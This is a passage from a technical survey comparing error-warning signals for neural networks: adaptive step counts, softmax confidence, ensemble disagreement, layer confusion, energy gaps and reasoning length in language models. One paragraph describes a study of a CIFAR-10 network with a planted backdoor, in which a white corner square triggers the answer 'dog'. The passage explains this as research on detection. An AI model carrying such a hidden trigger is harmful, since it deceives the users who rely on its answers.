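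Even training the halting unit to predict correctness doesn't guarantee a good signal. On Maze-Hard, where the network has to find a shortest path through each maze, Sghaier and colleagues found that at least one of 100 noisy runs matched the stored path on 95.7% of mazes. Choosing the run with the highest halting score gave only 84.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 83.8% from a single run without noise. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, which also uses the halting unit to guide noisy runs, also found the unit a poor guide on Maze-Hard, though it worked well on Sudoku-Extreme.

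The labels cause part of the problem. A maze can have several shortest paths, but the dataset stores only one, so the others count as errors. When Sghaier and colleagues accepted any shortest path, the gap between the best available run and the chosen one narrowed from 11.2 to 6.7 percentage points. A halting unit trained on such labels may also learn to treat some correct answers as errors. The same could happen with photographs if the training set labels a picture of a cat and a dog only as "dog".

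Errors in Sudoku and fact recall differ from errors in image classification. A completed Sudoku grid either satisfies the rules or breaks them, so a network can learn to recognize a wrong grid from the grid itself, and an ordinary program can check it without any warning signal. For fact recall, the network either has the answer stored or does not. If a network labels a photograph of a ginger cat "fox", the label breaks no rule that the network could check, and the photograph may closely resemble its training images.

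Ambiguous images also limit how well any warning signal can predict errors. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 handwritten digits, getting all 800 clear ones right and half of the 200 ambiguous ones wrong. The best possible count would be high for every ambiguous digit and low for every clear one, but it wouldn't separate the 100 wrong guesses from the 100 right ones. Its AUROC would be 0.94, and no training method could raise it.

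## Comparing the count with softmax confidence and ensemble disagreement

A step count that predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.83 is little use by itself if softmax confidence reaches 0.90 on the same answers, because the classifier already outputs the confidence. The count may still be worth keeping if it flags errors that the confidence misses. Judging the count requires measuring how well each signal predicts errors alone, and how much the count improves a warning that already uses the confidence.

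### Conditions for a fair comparison

The developer has to score every signal on the same answers to the same inputs. Suppose an early-exit network is right on 90% of test inputs when it stops early and 92% at full depth. Testing the count against the early answers and the confidence against the full-depth answers would give AUROCs for different sets of errors.

Early exits also complicate the comparison with softmax confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, every input that stops before the cap has a confidence between 0.9 and 1. This removes much of the variation that makes confidence useful, so the count might look better than softmax only because of the threshold. A stronger baseline is the probability that the full network gives to the class chosen at the early exit. Computing it requires running the full network on every test input, but the early-exit answers stay the same.

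An ensemble averages its members' outputs, so some of its answers differ from those of a single member. To keep the answers fixed, the developer can use one member as the classifier and its disagreement with the other four as the warning score. The ensemble's error rate is still worth reporting, because better answers may be reason enough to use the ensemble.

The softmax baseline should also be as strong as a developer could easily make it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists several measures computed from the same class scores, including the gap between the two highest scores, the entropy and the highest raw score. It also cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate measures rarely detected errors better. The choice among the simple measures may matter little when there are few classes. On the ten-class test set of *ShiftGuard*,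 the highest probability and the entropy ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 1.000 to three decimal places.

The predicted class is another baseline that takes no extra computation. The *ShiftGuard* classifier recognized 97.1% of automobiles but only 83.7% of cats, and it most often confused cats with dogs. A count that was only higher for pets than for vehicles would predict errors better than chance, but it would not help distinguish a good photograph of a cat from a bad one. Computing the AUROC separately for each predicted class would show whether the count has this limitation.

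The methods being compared must also use the same amount of computation. If an ensemble of five networks predicts errors better than a single network, one network five times as large might predict them better still. The developer can either enlarge the single network or shrink the ensemble until both use the same amount of computation.

Finally, each bootstrap iteration should compute both signals' AUROCs on the same resampled inputs and record the difference. AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86 can have overlapping confidence intervals even if their difference is clearly above zero, because an unusually difficult sample lowers both.

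### Testing whether the count adds information

Suppose a classifier answers 600 test inputs with a confidence above 0.9, and the developer divides them by step count.

| Inputs with confidence above 0.9 | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few steps | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Many steps | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |

If the count added nothing, both groups would have an error rate of about 3.3%, or about 17 errors among the fast answers and three among the slow ones. If the 20 errors were distributed at random, the chance of ten or more falling in the slow group would be less than one in a thousand. The count therefore separates safer inputs from riskier ones where a threshold of 0.9 does not. Refusing the slow ones would remove half the errors and lose 90 correct answers.

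But a confidence range of 0.9 to 1 is wide. Suppose the fast inputs have a confidence of about 0.98 and the slow ones just over 0.9. A calibrated classifier would be wrong on about 2% of the fast inputs and 10% of the slow ones, which are the rates in the table, so confidence would account for the difference. The developer could use narrower ranges, but dividing 20 errors among ten ranges leaves an average of two in each, too few to compare error rates reliably.

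Logistic regression avoids this problem by using the exact confidence of every input:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = a + b \ln \frac{c}{1-c} + d N.$$

Here $c$ is the softmax confidence, $N$ is the step count, and the program fits $a$, $b$ and $d$ to labelled data. At a given confidence, each extra step multiplies the odds of an error by $e^d$, so if $d$ is zero, the count doesn't help predict errors.

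In the table, the odds of an error are 10 to 90 for slow answers and 10 to 490 for fast ones, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4 (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 13.5). The regression gives the same result if it omits softmax confidence and replaces $N$ with a yes-or-no term for slow answers. If adding softmax confidence brings the ratio down to about 1, the count predicted errors only because it tracked softmax confidence.

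The regression can mislead if its form is too simple. It needs a separate term for inputs at the cap, because their error rate may be much higher than the trend in the other counts would predict. The confidence term should allow for a curve, because if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, the count can correct some of the misfit, and $d$ will differ from zero even though the count contains no new information. A term for each predicted class is also sensible.

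Even a reliably nonzero $d$ may be too small to matter. To measure what a user would gain from the count, the developer should fit the regression on one set of inputs, with and without the count, and compare the AUROC and the error rate at a fixed coverage on another set.

Other signals have often failed this kind of test. *ShiftGuard* used a score based on how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The score predicted errors on its own, but less well than confidence did. Adding it to confidence and entropy made the warning worse in the one run reported. Only about 76 of the 1,000 images used to build the scores were misclassified, which may have been too few to find good weights.

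Shin and Kim (2026) give a more general explanation in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Many signals taken from a network's internal features measure how well separated the classes are. Softmax confidence already reflects that separation, so adding these signals to it doesn't help. The signal that remained useful measured how typical an image was of its class in ways that hardly affect the confidence. Shin and Kim also found that the improvement was larger when the softmax baseline was worse. If step counts behave similarly, adding one should help more when softmax has an AUROC of 0.75 than when it has 0.95.

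### Overthinking and the confusion score

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) made an early attempt to improve on softmax confidence with information from inside the network. They attached six small classifiers to standard image networks, at points between about 15% and 90% of the total computation, to track how the answer changed from layer to layer. Their main example was VGG-16, trained to sort Tiny ImageNet photographs into 200 classes. They froze its weights and trained only the added classifiers, so its final answers stayed the same.

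At least one of the six internal classifiers had the right answer on 71% of the test images. Kaya and colleagues counted all of these as *overthinking*, even where the later layers kept the right answer and only wasted computation. The network misclassified 41% of the images, and an internal classifier had been right on nearly two in five of those, or 16% of all images. Across the networks and image collections in the study, this share of errors was as high as about half.

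Stopping early recovers few of these answers because the program has no reliable way to identify a correct one among the seven. Choosing by confidence raised this network's accuracy from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, whereas picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have raised it to 75%.

The correct internal answers that the network later replaced with wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. An early-exit network would usually continue past them to a later exit and give a wrong answer with a high count. This is one way a high count could indicate an error, although Kaya and colleagues did not test whether the count predicts errors.

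They tested a score called *confusion*, which adds up the distances between the final class probabilities and those at each internal classifier:

$$\text{confusion} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert p_{\text{final}} - p_i \rVert_1.$$

The distance is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between an internal classifier's probabilities and the final ones. Suppose a smaller network has two classes, three internal classifiers and final probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "fox". If the internal classifiers give "cat" probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the distances are 1.4, 0.6 and 0, and the confusion is their sum, 2. If they give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the confusion is 0.2, although the final confidence is 0.9 in both cases.

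Kaya and colleagues found that 228 of 4,135 misclassified images (5.5%) had lower confusion than the average correctly classified image. By contrast, 980 (24%) had higher softmax confidence than the average correctly classified image. Both counts used the same predictions, and the comparison appears to favor confusion strongly.

This comparison leaves out false alarms. Correct answers had an average confidence of 0.93. Most were probably close to 1, with a few much lower values pulling down the average. If 55% of correct answers had above-average confusion but only 25% had below-average confidence, confusion would catch 94.5% of the errors and flag 55% of the correct answers, while confidence would catch 76% and flag 25%. A stricter confidence threshold that also flagged 55% of the correct answers might catch just as many errors. Kaya and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, so their figures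 don't establish which signal is better. An AUROC for each signal would have shown this.

Confusion measures disagreement between layers rather than the number of steps. The layers are somewhat like an ensemble whose members share most of their parts. Computing confusion requires the final probabilities, so the network has to run to the end on every input.

Disagreement between layers can reveal changes that the final output does not show. Kaya and colleagues also examined a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%.

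### An energy score that fell short of softmax

Predictive coding networks seem well suited to giving a better signal than softmax, because their energy (the total prediction error) depends on every layer, not only the output. Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, tested this on CIFAR-10. The probe fixes the output at each of the ten classes in turn, lets the other values settle for 13 steps and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies is the confidence.

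The softmax score in the comparison was the gap between the two highest probabilities.

| Passes through the training data | AUROC of the energy gap | AUROC of softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| 15 | 0.754 | 0.832 |
| 20 | 0.777 | 0.851 |
| 25 | 0.766 | 0.871 |

Cacioli explains the shortfall by breaking the energy for class $k$ into three parts:

$$E_k \approx -\ln p_k + R_k + C.$$

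Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability, $R_k$ is a remainder that depends on the class, and $C$ is the same for every class. The softmax term comes from the layer just below the output. The network is trained to predict that layer's values from the correct label, so the prediction error there is small for a class that fits the image and large for one that does not. Cacioli argues that this error roughly equals the negative logarithm of the softmax probability, plus a constant. The remainder comes from the lower layers, and training does not link it to whether class $k$ is correct.

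Subtracting the lowest energy from the second-lowest cancels $C$:

$$E_{(2)} - E_{(1)} \approx \ln \frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}} + R_{(2)} - R_{(1)}.$$

Softmax already provides the logarithm, and the difference between the remainders acts as noise. Suppose the logarithm is 3 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the remainders add −1.5 to the first and 1 to the second, the energy gaps are 1.5 and 2, so the wrong answer has the larger gap and looks more reliable. Treating the difference as noise is an approximation. The energy gap could still outperform softmax, because a remainder might happen to correlate with correctness even if training does not link the two.

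The more important result for step counts is that the internal values hardly moved. The average change over 13 steps was between 0.00016 and 0.0021, depending on the layer, and the energy fell only from 25.09 to 25.07. A single forward pass had already placed the values almost at their resting point, much as in the equilibrium model whose solver returned its starting state. Counting settling steps in such a network therefore measures almost nothing. Cacioli had registered the hypothesis that the settling process itself would help predict errors, but abandoned it after finding so little settling.

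The study used only one small network, one random seed and 1,280 test images. With about 280 softmax errors, the choice of test images could shift the softmax AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, which is too little to explain the final gap of 0.105, but another training run might give a different gap. The two scores also produced different answers, 69.9% correct for energy and 78.2% for softmax, and each AUROC was probably computed on that score's own errors.

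A control experiment compared the two scores on more equal terms. Cacioli trained a conventional network, froze it and added layers that predict each layer from the one above. The two scores were almost equally accurate, at 71.1% and 71.2%, and had similar AUROCs, at 0.767 for energy and 0.777 for softmax. Cacioli attributes the smaller gap to a remainder that was nearly the same for every class. In both cases, the energy score required ten settling runs per image and did no better than softmax.

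Cacioli recommends writing out the formula for a new score before building it, to check whether it reduces to a familiar one. An early-exit count fails this check because it is a coarser version of the confidences that determine it.

### Confidence rules and learned halting units

Looped transformers allow a similar comparison between simple and learned stopping rules. A learned halting unit in these models usually ends the computation and, during training, determines how much each loop's answer contributes to the loss. Popescu and colleagues separated these functions by giving each loop a fixed weight during training and adding a stopping rule afterwards. The table gives the average number of loops their models needed on arithmetic expressions, over three training runs with a maximum of six loops.

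| Training and stopping rule | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, stop when the gap between the top two scores is large | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Learned halting unit, one layer | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Learned halting unit, two layers | 3.58 | Not reached |

To find out why the learned units did worse, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new halting units to them. The new units worked well on a model trained with fixed weights, but on a model trained jointly with a halting unit, they did no better than the original unit. The main problem was therefore the internal states that joint training had produced, not how well the halting unit could choose among them.

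The results were more even on Ouro, a family of pretrained language models with up to four loops. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's own halting unit with the simple rule that did best on validation data, using two models and six question sets. Of the 12 comparisons, the simple rule was more accurate in five, used fewer loops in seven and did both in three. Several of the differences were small, and each came from a single run.

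These experiments tested when to stop, not whether the answer was wrong, but they also show how much the count depends on the stopping rule. One arithmetic model was between 99.5% and 100% accurate under several rules, yet it averaged 1.26 loops with a confidence rule, 2.32 with a rule based on changes in the predicted probabilities, and 5.80 with one based on movement of the internal state. If the developer picks the confidence rule because it saves the most computation, the count is again derived from confidence, and only the regression can show whether the count adds any information beyond confidence.

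### Iterations in place of ensemble members

A network that repeatedly revises its output produces several answers to the same input, which a developer can compare as if they came from separate networks. *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks* (Durasov, Oner and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on aerial photographs. The network marks the roads in a photograph, then receives its own output as an extra input and marks them again, for three iterations in all. The warning score for each pixel is the variance of the three outputs at that pixel.

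If a pixel's outputs over three iterations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the variance is zero. If they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, it is 0.08, although the final output is the same. Both cases take three iterations, so the score depends on how much the output changes and not on a step count. During training, Durasov and colleagues compared the output of every iteration with the correct answer, so the early outputs are also predictions of that answer.

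The score was compared with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout, which runs one network repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of it. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the actual error, averaged over square sections of the photographs. It gives the computation each method needs as a multiple of that needed by a single standard network.

| Signal | Correlation, city roads | Correlation, Massachusetts roads | Training cost | Cost of use |
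|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation across iterations | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.79 | 0.76 | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |

Iteration did slightly worse than the ensemble on one collection and clearly better on the other, with little more than half the computation. A comparison at equal computation would use an ensemble of about three networks, which would probably predict errors somewhat less well than five. The iterative network also found the roads more accurately on most measures, so each score was tested on a different set of errors. The result is good evidence that the iterative network is a better system for this task, but weaker evidence that variation across iterations predicts errors better than ensemble disagreement does.

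In aerodynamics experiments, Durasov and colleagues tested whether the score could identify unfamiliar shapes, using the 200 best-performing designs, which they had kept out of training. The score's AUROC was 0.87 for wing sections and 0.86 for cars, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for ensembles. They also counted the iterations until the output converged, the study's closest measure to a step count, and found that unfamiliar shapes generally took significantly more.

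In the experiment on MNIST digits, the variation score and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.985 with a convolutional classifier. However, the task was to tell digits from pictures of clothing, so the result doesn't show whether either score would identify misclassified digits.

### What ensembles are good at

The benefit of using an ensemble also depends on whether the goal is to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet photographs using a common network design, ResNet50. They found a single network "highly competitive" at declining to classify inputs it would probably get wrong, although some methods did better. Ensembles clearly beat the single network at spotting images unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures.

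An ensemble therefore doesn't seem worth the extra training time if its only purpose is to rank errors on familiar photographs. On ImageNet, ensemble-based models took about 25 hours to train, compared with about three for a single model. But the benchmark may understate what ensembles can do. Its ImageNet ensemble members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so they may have shared more mistakes than networks trained separately from scratch.

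The score for refusing likely errors was the average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the system refused more and more of them. An ensemble's higher overall accuracy also raises this score, so if the single network was still competitive, the ensemble's advantage in ranking inputs by how likely they are to be misclassified was probably small.

### The closest approach to a direct test

None of these studies evaluates a step count, softmax confidence and ensemble disagreement on the same answers from one image classifier. *Towards free-response paradigm* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It studies spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Brighter pixels produce pulses more often, but the timing is random, so each step provides another noisy sample of the photograph. A spiking network therefore resembles a person gathering evidence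 much more than a standard network does.

The network keeps a running total for each class. One of its stopping rules ends the run when the highest total exceeds the second-highest by a set amount. Zhu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well stopping time predicted errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it was above 0.5 on all three for every adaptive rule they tried. The network got nearly half the CIFAR-10 answers wrong, so on that dataset it was a much weaker classifier than most developers would use.

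They also tested softmax confidence, but on the parent network from which they built the spiking one. The parent computes average pulse rates directly instead of simulating individual pulses. Softmax confidence was among the parent's best warning signals. The two networks can give different answers to the same photograph, so the AUROCs for softmax confidence and stopping time are not directly comparable. They did not test an ensemble.

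The two signals should overlap, because the parent network's softmax confidence depends largely on the difference between the class scores, which also affects how soon the spiking network stops. If one class's lead grows by 2 points per step and the required lead is 50, the spiking network stops after about 25 steps. At 1 point per step, it stops after about 50. Zhu and colleagues found that inputs with high softmax confidence in the parent network tended to settle sooner in the spiking network.

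Unlike softmax confidence, the stopping time also depends on how noisy the evidence is. In parent networks with ordinary training, the amount of noise predicted errors hardly better than chance. It predicted them clearly better when the loss included an extra term linking the noise to whether the answer was right. The stopping times came from networks trained with this term, so they may contain information that softmax confidence lacks, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this by combining the two signals.

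A developer who trains an ensemble of adaptive networks could run the missing test with little extra work. The developer would use one member as the classifier and log its answer, step count and confidence for each test image, along with the other members' answers. The three AUROCs would then measure how well each signal predicts the same errors. Fitting the regression with confidence alone, then adding the count, then the disagreement, would show what each signal contributes. Repeating this with each member as the classifier would show how much the result varies between training runs.

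### Costs and combinations

| Signal | Extra training | Extra computation for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | None |
| Step count | None if the network already stops adaptively | None |
| Confusion | Small internal classifiers | The internal classifiers, and no early stopping |
| Variation across iterations | 1.8 times that of one network, on roads | 1.7 times that of one network, on roads |
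| Energy gap | A network that also predicts downwards | One settling run for each class |
| Ensemble of five | 4 times that of one network | 4 times that of one network |

The count takes no extra computation only if the developer wants an adaptive network anyway. Converting a conventional network just to get a count means retraining it, or at least adding exits, and possibly losing accuracy. Evaluating the stopping rule can also take time. In one measurement by Popescu and colleagues, a rule based on movement of the internal state made the model slower than it was when it ran all six loops.

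If the network already produces a count, softmax confidence is still the sensible starting point, and the count is worth adding only if it improves the regression on new inputs. If it doesn't, a developer can still log the count for other purposes, such as noticing a change in the data, but should not refuse answers because of it.

A developer can reserve an ensemble for doubtful inputs. In the example with 600 confident answers, this would mean running four more networks on only the 100 slow inputs. The average computation per input would be about 1.7 times that of a single network, instead of five times. The ensemble would recheck half of the errors, but not the ten among the fast answers. Running several networks and keeping the first answer, which beat averaging on Sudoku, does not solve this problem because it favors fast answers even when they are wrong.

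Running the ensemble on only some inputs is also risky if unfamiliar inputs are the main concern. Ensembles have their clearest advantage in detecting these inputs, and a single network may answer some of them quickly and with high confidence. The developer should then either run the ensemble on every input or first check, on a sample of unfamiliar data, that the count and the confidence would send most of the sample to the ensemble.

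## Using the length of written reasoning as the count

A classifier gives its answer a single softmax probability, but a language model that writes out its reasoning first has a probability for every token, and none of these is the probability that the final answer is right. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which proposes an error signal based on wording, reports that commercial services do not reveal the token probabilities of the reasoning. Counting tokens requires only the text, so researchers have tested whether the length of the reasoning predicts errors.

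### How writing differs from iterating

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. The reasoning ends when the model writes a special end-of-thinking marker, and the answer follows. This marker therefore acts as the stopping rule, and the token budget is the step cap.

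Unlike an internal iteration, a token is part of the output, so the token count depends on the wording as well as the amount of work. A model can write "15 × 12 = 180", or it can multiply 15 by 10 and by 2, add the results and check the sum, which gives the same answer but takes several times as many tokens. Because tokens are sampled at random, the same question can also produce a short text on one run and a long one on the next. One advantage of length over small step counts is that it takes thousands of different values, so ties are rare.

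The training data affect length too. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained language models on written records of a search algorithm solving mazes. The number of operations the algorithm needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the model's text was only loosely related to that number. The two correlated in only a few cases, where the mazes were closer to the training data. Palod and Stechly attribute this to approximate recall.

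Averages can hide how weak such a relationship is in individual cases. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, had six reasoning models and 1,854 people choose between pairs of offensive social media posts. Reasoning length and human response time correlated at 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged them by type of offensive language, but at only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, which are what a warning signal has to work on.

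### Strong on mathematics, weaker elsewhere

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested length as an error signal with eight models, each of which answered 1,171 problems eight times. The problems were competition mathematics with open-ended answers (from MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and multiple-choice questions (from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Two of the eight models are Qwen3 networks with their reasoning mode switched off, so they have the same weights as two others.

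| Model | Reasoning mode | Mean tokens, MATH-500 | AUROC of length, MATH-500 | AUROC of length, other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 771 | 0.929 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 6,105 | 0.897 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 859 | 0.893 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 5,251 | 0.868 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 4,376 | 0.865 | 0.75 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 5,155 | 0.857 | 0.78 |
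| Qwen3-32B | Off | 878 | 0.854 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1,200 | 0.838 | 0.73 |

On MATH-500, length predicted errors well for every model, with a mean AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on the other benchmarks, and Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study. Length was the only one of four representative signals that got worse for all eight models. Overfitting can't explain the fall, because a raw count has no fitted weights.

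Answer format explains much of the variation in length's AUROC, which was 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended sets and 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets. Althoubi argues that length tracks difficulty across a wide range in competition mathematics but varies much less in responses to multiple-choice questions.

Lucky guesses also limit any signal on multiple-choice questions, because nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$, a random guess is right with probability $c$, and the model either knows the answer or guesses. It then knows a fraction $K$ of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC follows:

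$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions for which it chose a valid option. Random guessing gets 25% of such questions right, so the model solved about 18% of them and guessed more than half of its correct answers. With that much guessing, no signal could score above 0.735. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro, the limit was at least 0.98 for every model, so guessing explains little of the fall there.

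On MATH-500, agreement among the eight answers to a problem was a better signal than length, but it took eight times as much writing. Its AUROC was 0.918 to 0.956 across the four Qwen3 configurations, compared with 0.838 to 0.868 for length. Agreement is the language-model counterpart of ensemble disagreement.

### How much of the signal is problem difficulty

A high AUROC over a whole benchmark can come entirely from differences between problems. Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 easy problems and 40 of 100 hard ones wrong, always writes more on the hard ones, and within each group writes no more when it is wrong than when it is right. The AUROC is 0.75 over all 200 problems and 0.5 within each group. Such a count can identify the hard problems, but not which answers to them are wrong.

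Comparing several answers to the same problem removes this effect. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 problems from a small reasoning model. Among finished answers to the same problem, length separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.715 on MATH500 and 0.636 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Length therefore helps predict errors even when the problem is held fixed, but less than Althoubi's figures might suggest. The comparison is rough because the models differ and only 31 of Mallappa's 200 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong finished answers.

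### Whether reasoning training creates the signal

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, reached a different conclusion about training. They compared six reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from, on ten datasets made up mostly of knowledge questions. Length became a useful signal only after reasoning training. In one of the trained models, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of length averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. Length was about as good a signal as the models' own stated confidence. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them beat either one alone in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models.

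A possible explanation is that GRPO, a common training method, penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long, because it divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and with a variant that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division is therefore not necessary for the effect, although both increases are small.

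Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the answer format. Devic and colleagues' average AUROCs for reasoning models fall within Althoubi's range for multiple-choice questions, although a few results on single datasets were slightly higher. The strongest result on MATH-500 came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training. That is good evidence against the claim that length is informative only in models with reasoning training. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker evidence, because switching the reasoning mode off does not undo the training.

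However, the question format does not explain why length became a better signal on the same knowledge questions after training. Both findings could hold if the signal depends on how much the length varies. Almost any model writes a long solution to a competition problem, but a model without reasoning training may write little about a trivia question. The division between multiple-choice and open-ended questions is also inexact, since OpenThinker2's best result was on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer.

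Text classification is closer to what most classifiers do. In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) asked five reasoning models whether phrases were idiomatic or literal, and also gave them a related task on the meaning of idioms. They found no consistent link between reasoning length and correctness. The strongest correlation was −0.305, which they equate with 11% of the variance. For one model on Galician sentences, correct answers tended to have longer reasoning.

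These correlations can understate how well length predicts errors, because a correlation with a rare event is usually small. The strongest came from a model that was wrong on about 5% of inputs. If the lengths of its right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be about 0.84. Under the same assumption, another model's correlation of −0.177, with about 14% errors, gives an AUROC of 0.64. The smallest model did no better than chance on some of the two-way tasks, so most of its correct answers there were probably guesses that no signal could have identified. Wrong labels may also have hidden part of the relationship. Phelps and colleagues checked samples of the three largest models' apparent errors and judged between a third and 60% of them to be valid answers.

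### Comparing answers of matched length

Length can also make other signals look better than they are. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested for this with three reasoning models on four benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the answers into ten equal groups by token count, computed each signal's AUROC within every group and averaged the results.

| Signal | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, matched length |
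|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Effect of random changes to the weights | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average entropy of the token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The second signal resembles ensemble disagreement because it compares five runs of slightly different networks. It was the best of the three signals before matching, but much of its advantage came from length. Average entropy needs no extra runs, and matching barely reduced its performance.

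Matching answers by length rules out the possibility that a signal predicts errors only because it rises with length. Length itself necessarily scores about 0.5 in this test because the answers in each group have nearly the same length, so that score does not show that length is useless. Questions within a group can still differ in difficulty, since an easy question may get a wordy answer and a hard one a terse answer.

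Other signals have also performed near chance once the effect of length was removed. Mallappa examined a score that averages the model's confidence over 2,048 tokens at a time and keeps the lowest average. A longer text gives this average more chances to dip. After a regression removed the effect of length, the score's AUROC was 0.49 on MATH500 and 0.52 on GSM8K. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, and the AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 once length was removed. Althoubi concludes that these counts are a proxy for length. But such words often mark points where the text could have continued differently, and Devic and colleagues see them as a main reason that length is informative. Removing length statistically can't settle which explanation is right, because it would also remove any real uncertainty that had made the text longer.

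### Inserting text before an unchanged answer

Braun and colleagues also changed the length of the reasoning directly. They asked Gemma 4, one of their three models, 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, and had it answer without reasoning. They then filled the reasoning section with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it. At each length they checked that the model would still choose this answer.

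The question, the answer and its correctness stay the same, so any change in a signal comes from the inserted text. Matching can't rule out differences in difficulty or correctness this way. Signals that add up uncertainty over tokens rose with length, and signals that average it moved toward the average uncertainty of the inserted counting text. For example, if the answer is one token with an uncertainty of 0.5 and each of 1,000 inserted tokens has an uncertainty of 0.01, the sum rises from 0.5 to 10.5 and the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

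The researchers set the length themselves, so the experiment tests those other signals, not length. It shows that a long text doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong. But counting is far more predictable than ordinary reasoning, and the questions were easy, so the experiment can't show how well any signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Setting a limit on length

A developer who wants to refuse answers above a certain length has to choose the limit separately for each model and task. On MATH-500, a limit of 5,000 tokens would be below the average length for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and more than six times the average for Gemma-3-27B. Small differences in training also affect the choice of limit. In the GRPO experiment, the median correct answer on TriviaQA had 631 characters with the standard method and 921 with the variant, while the median wrong answer had 836 and 1,093. A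 limit of 900 characters would exclude fewer than half of the wrong answers from the model trained with the standard method, but more than half of the correct answers from the model trained with the variant.

A limit chosen on one model may not work on another, even if the signal ranks inputs well on both. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, including length, on one family of models and applied it to another. The AUROC usually did not fall much, but the estimated probabilities could be far off. With weights fitted on Gemma-3, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy on Olmo-3 was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for weights fitted on Olmo-3.

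Where possible, the test questions should be labeled by difficulty, with a separate AUROC for each level. Devic and colleagues did this for 10,000 mathematics questions that another language model had rated for difficulty, and length predicted errors better than chance at every level. Without ratings, the developer can draw several answers to each question and compare them, as Mallappa did. The regression on confidence and step count also works here, with the logarithm of length in place of the step count.

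Truncated texts need to be analyzed as a separate group because a language model that runs out of tokens may give no answer, unlike a capped classifier. In Mallappa's MATH500 run, 17.7% of the texts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, and these made up more than four fifths of all errors. Including them would make length look like an excellent signal of error, although a missing answer can be detected without measuring length. Dropping them without a note would raise the reported accuracy from 78.6% to about 95.5%. The truncated share also depends on the task. Althoubi's models reached a limit of 32,768 tokens on fewer than 1% of MATH-500 attempts but on up to 11.4% of AIME attempts.

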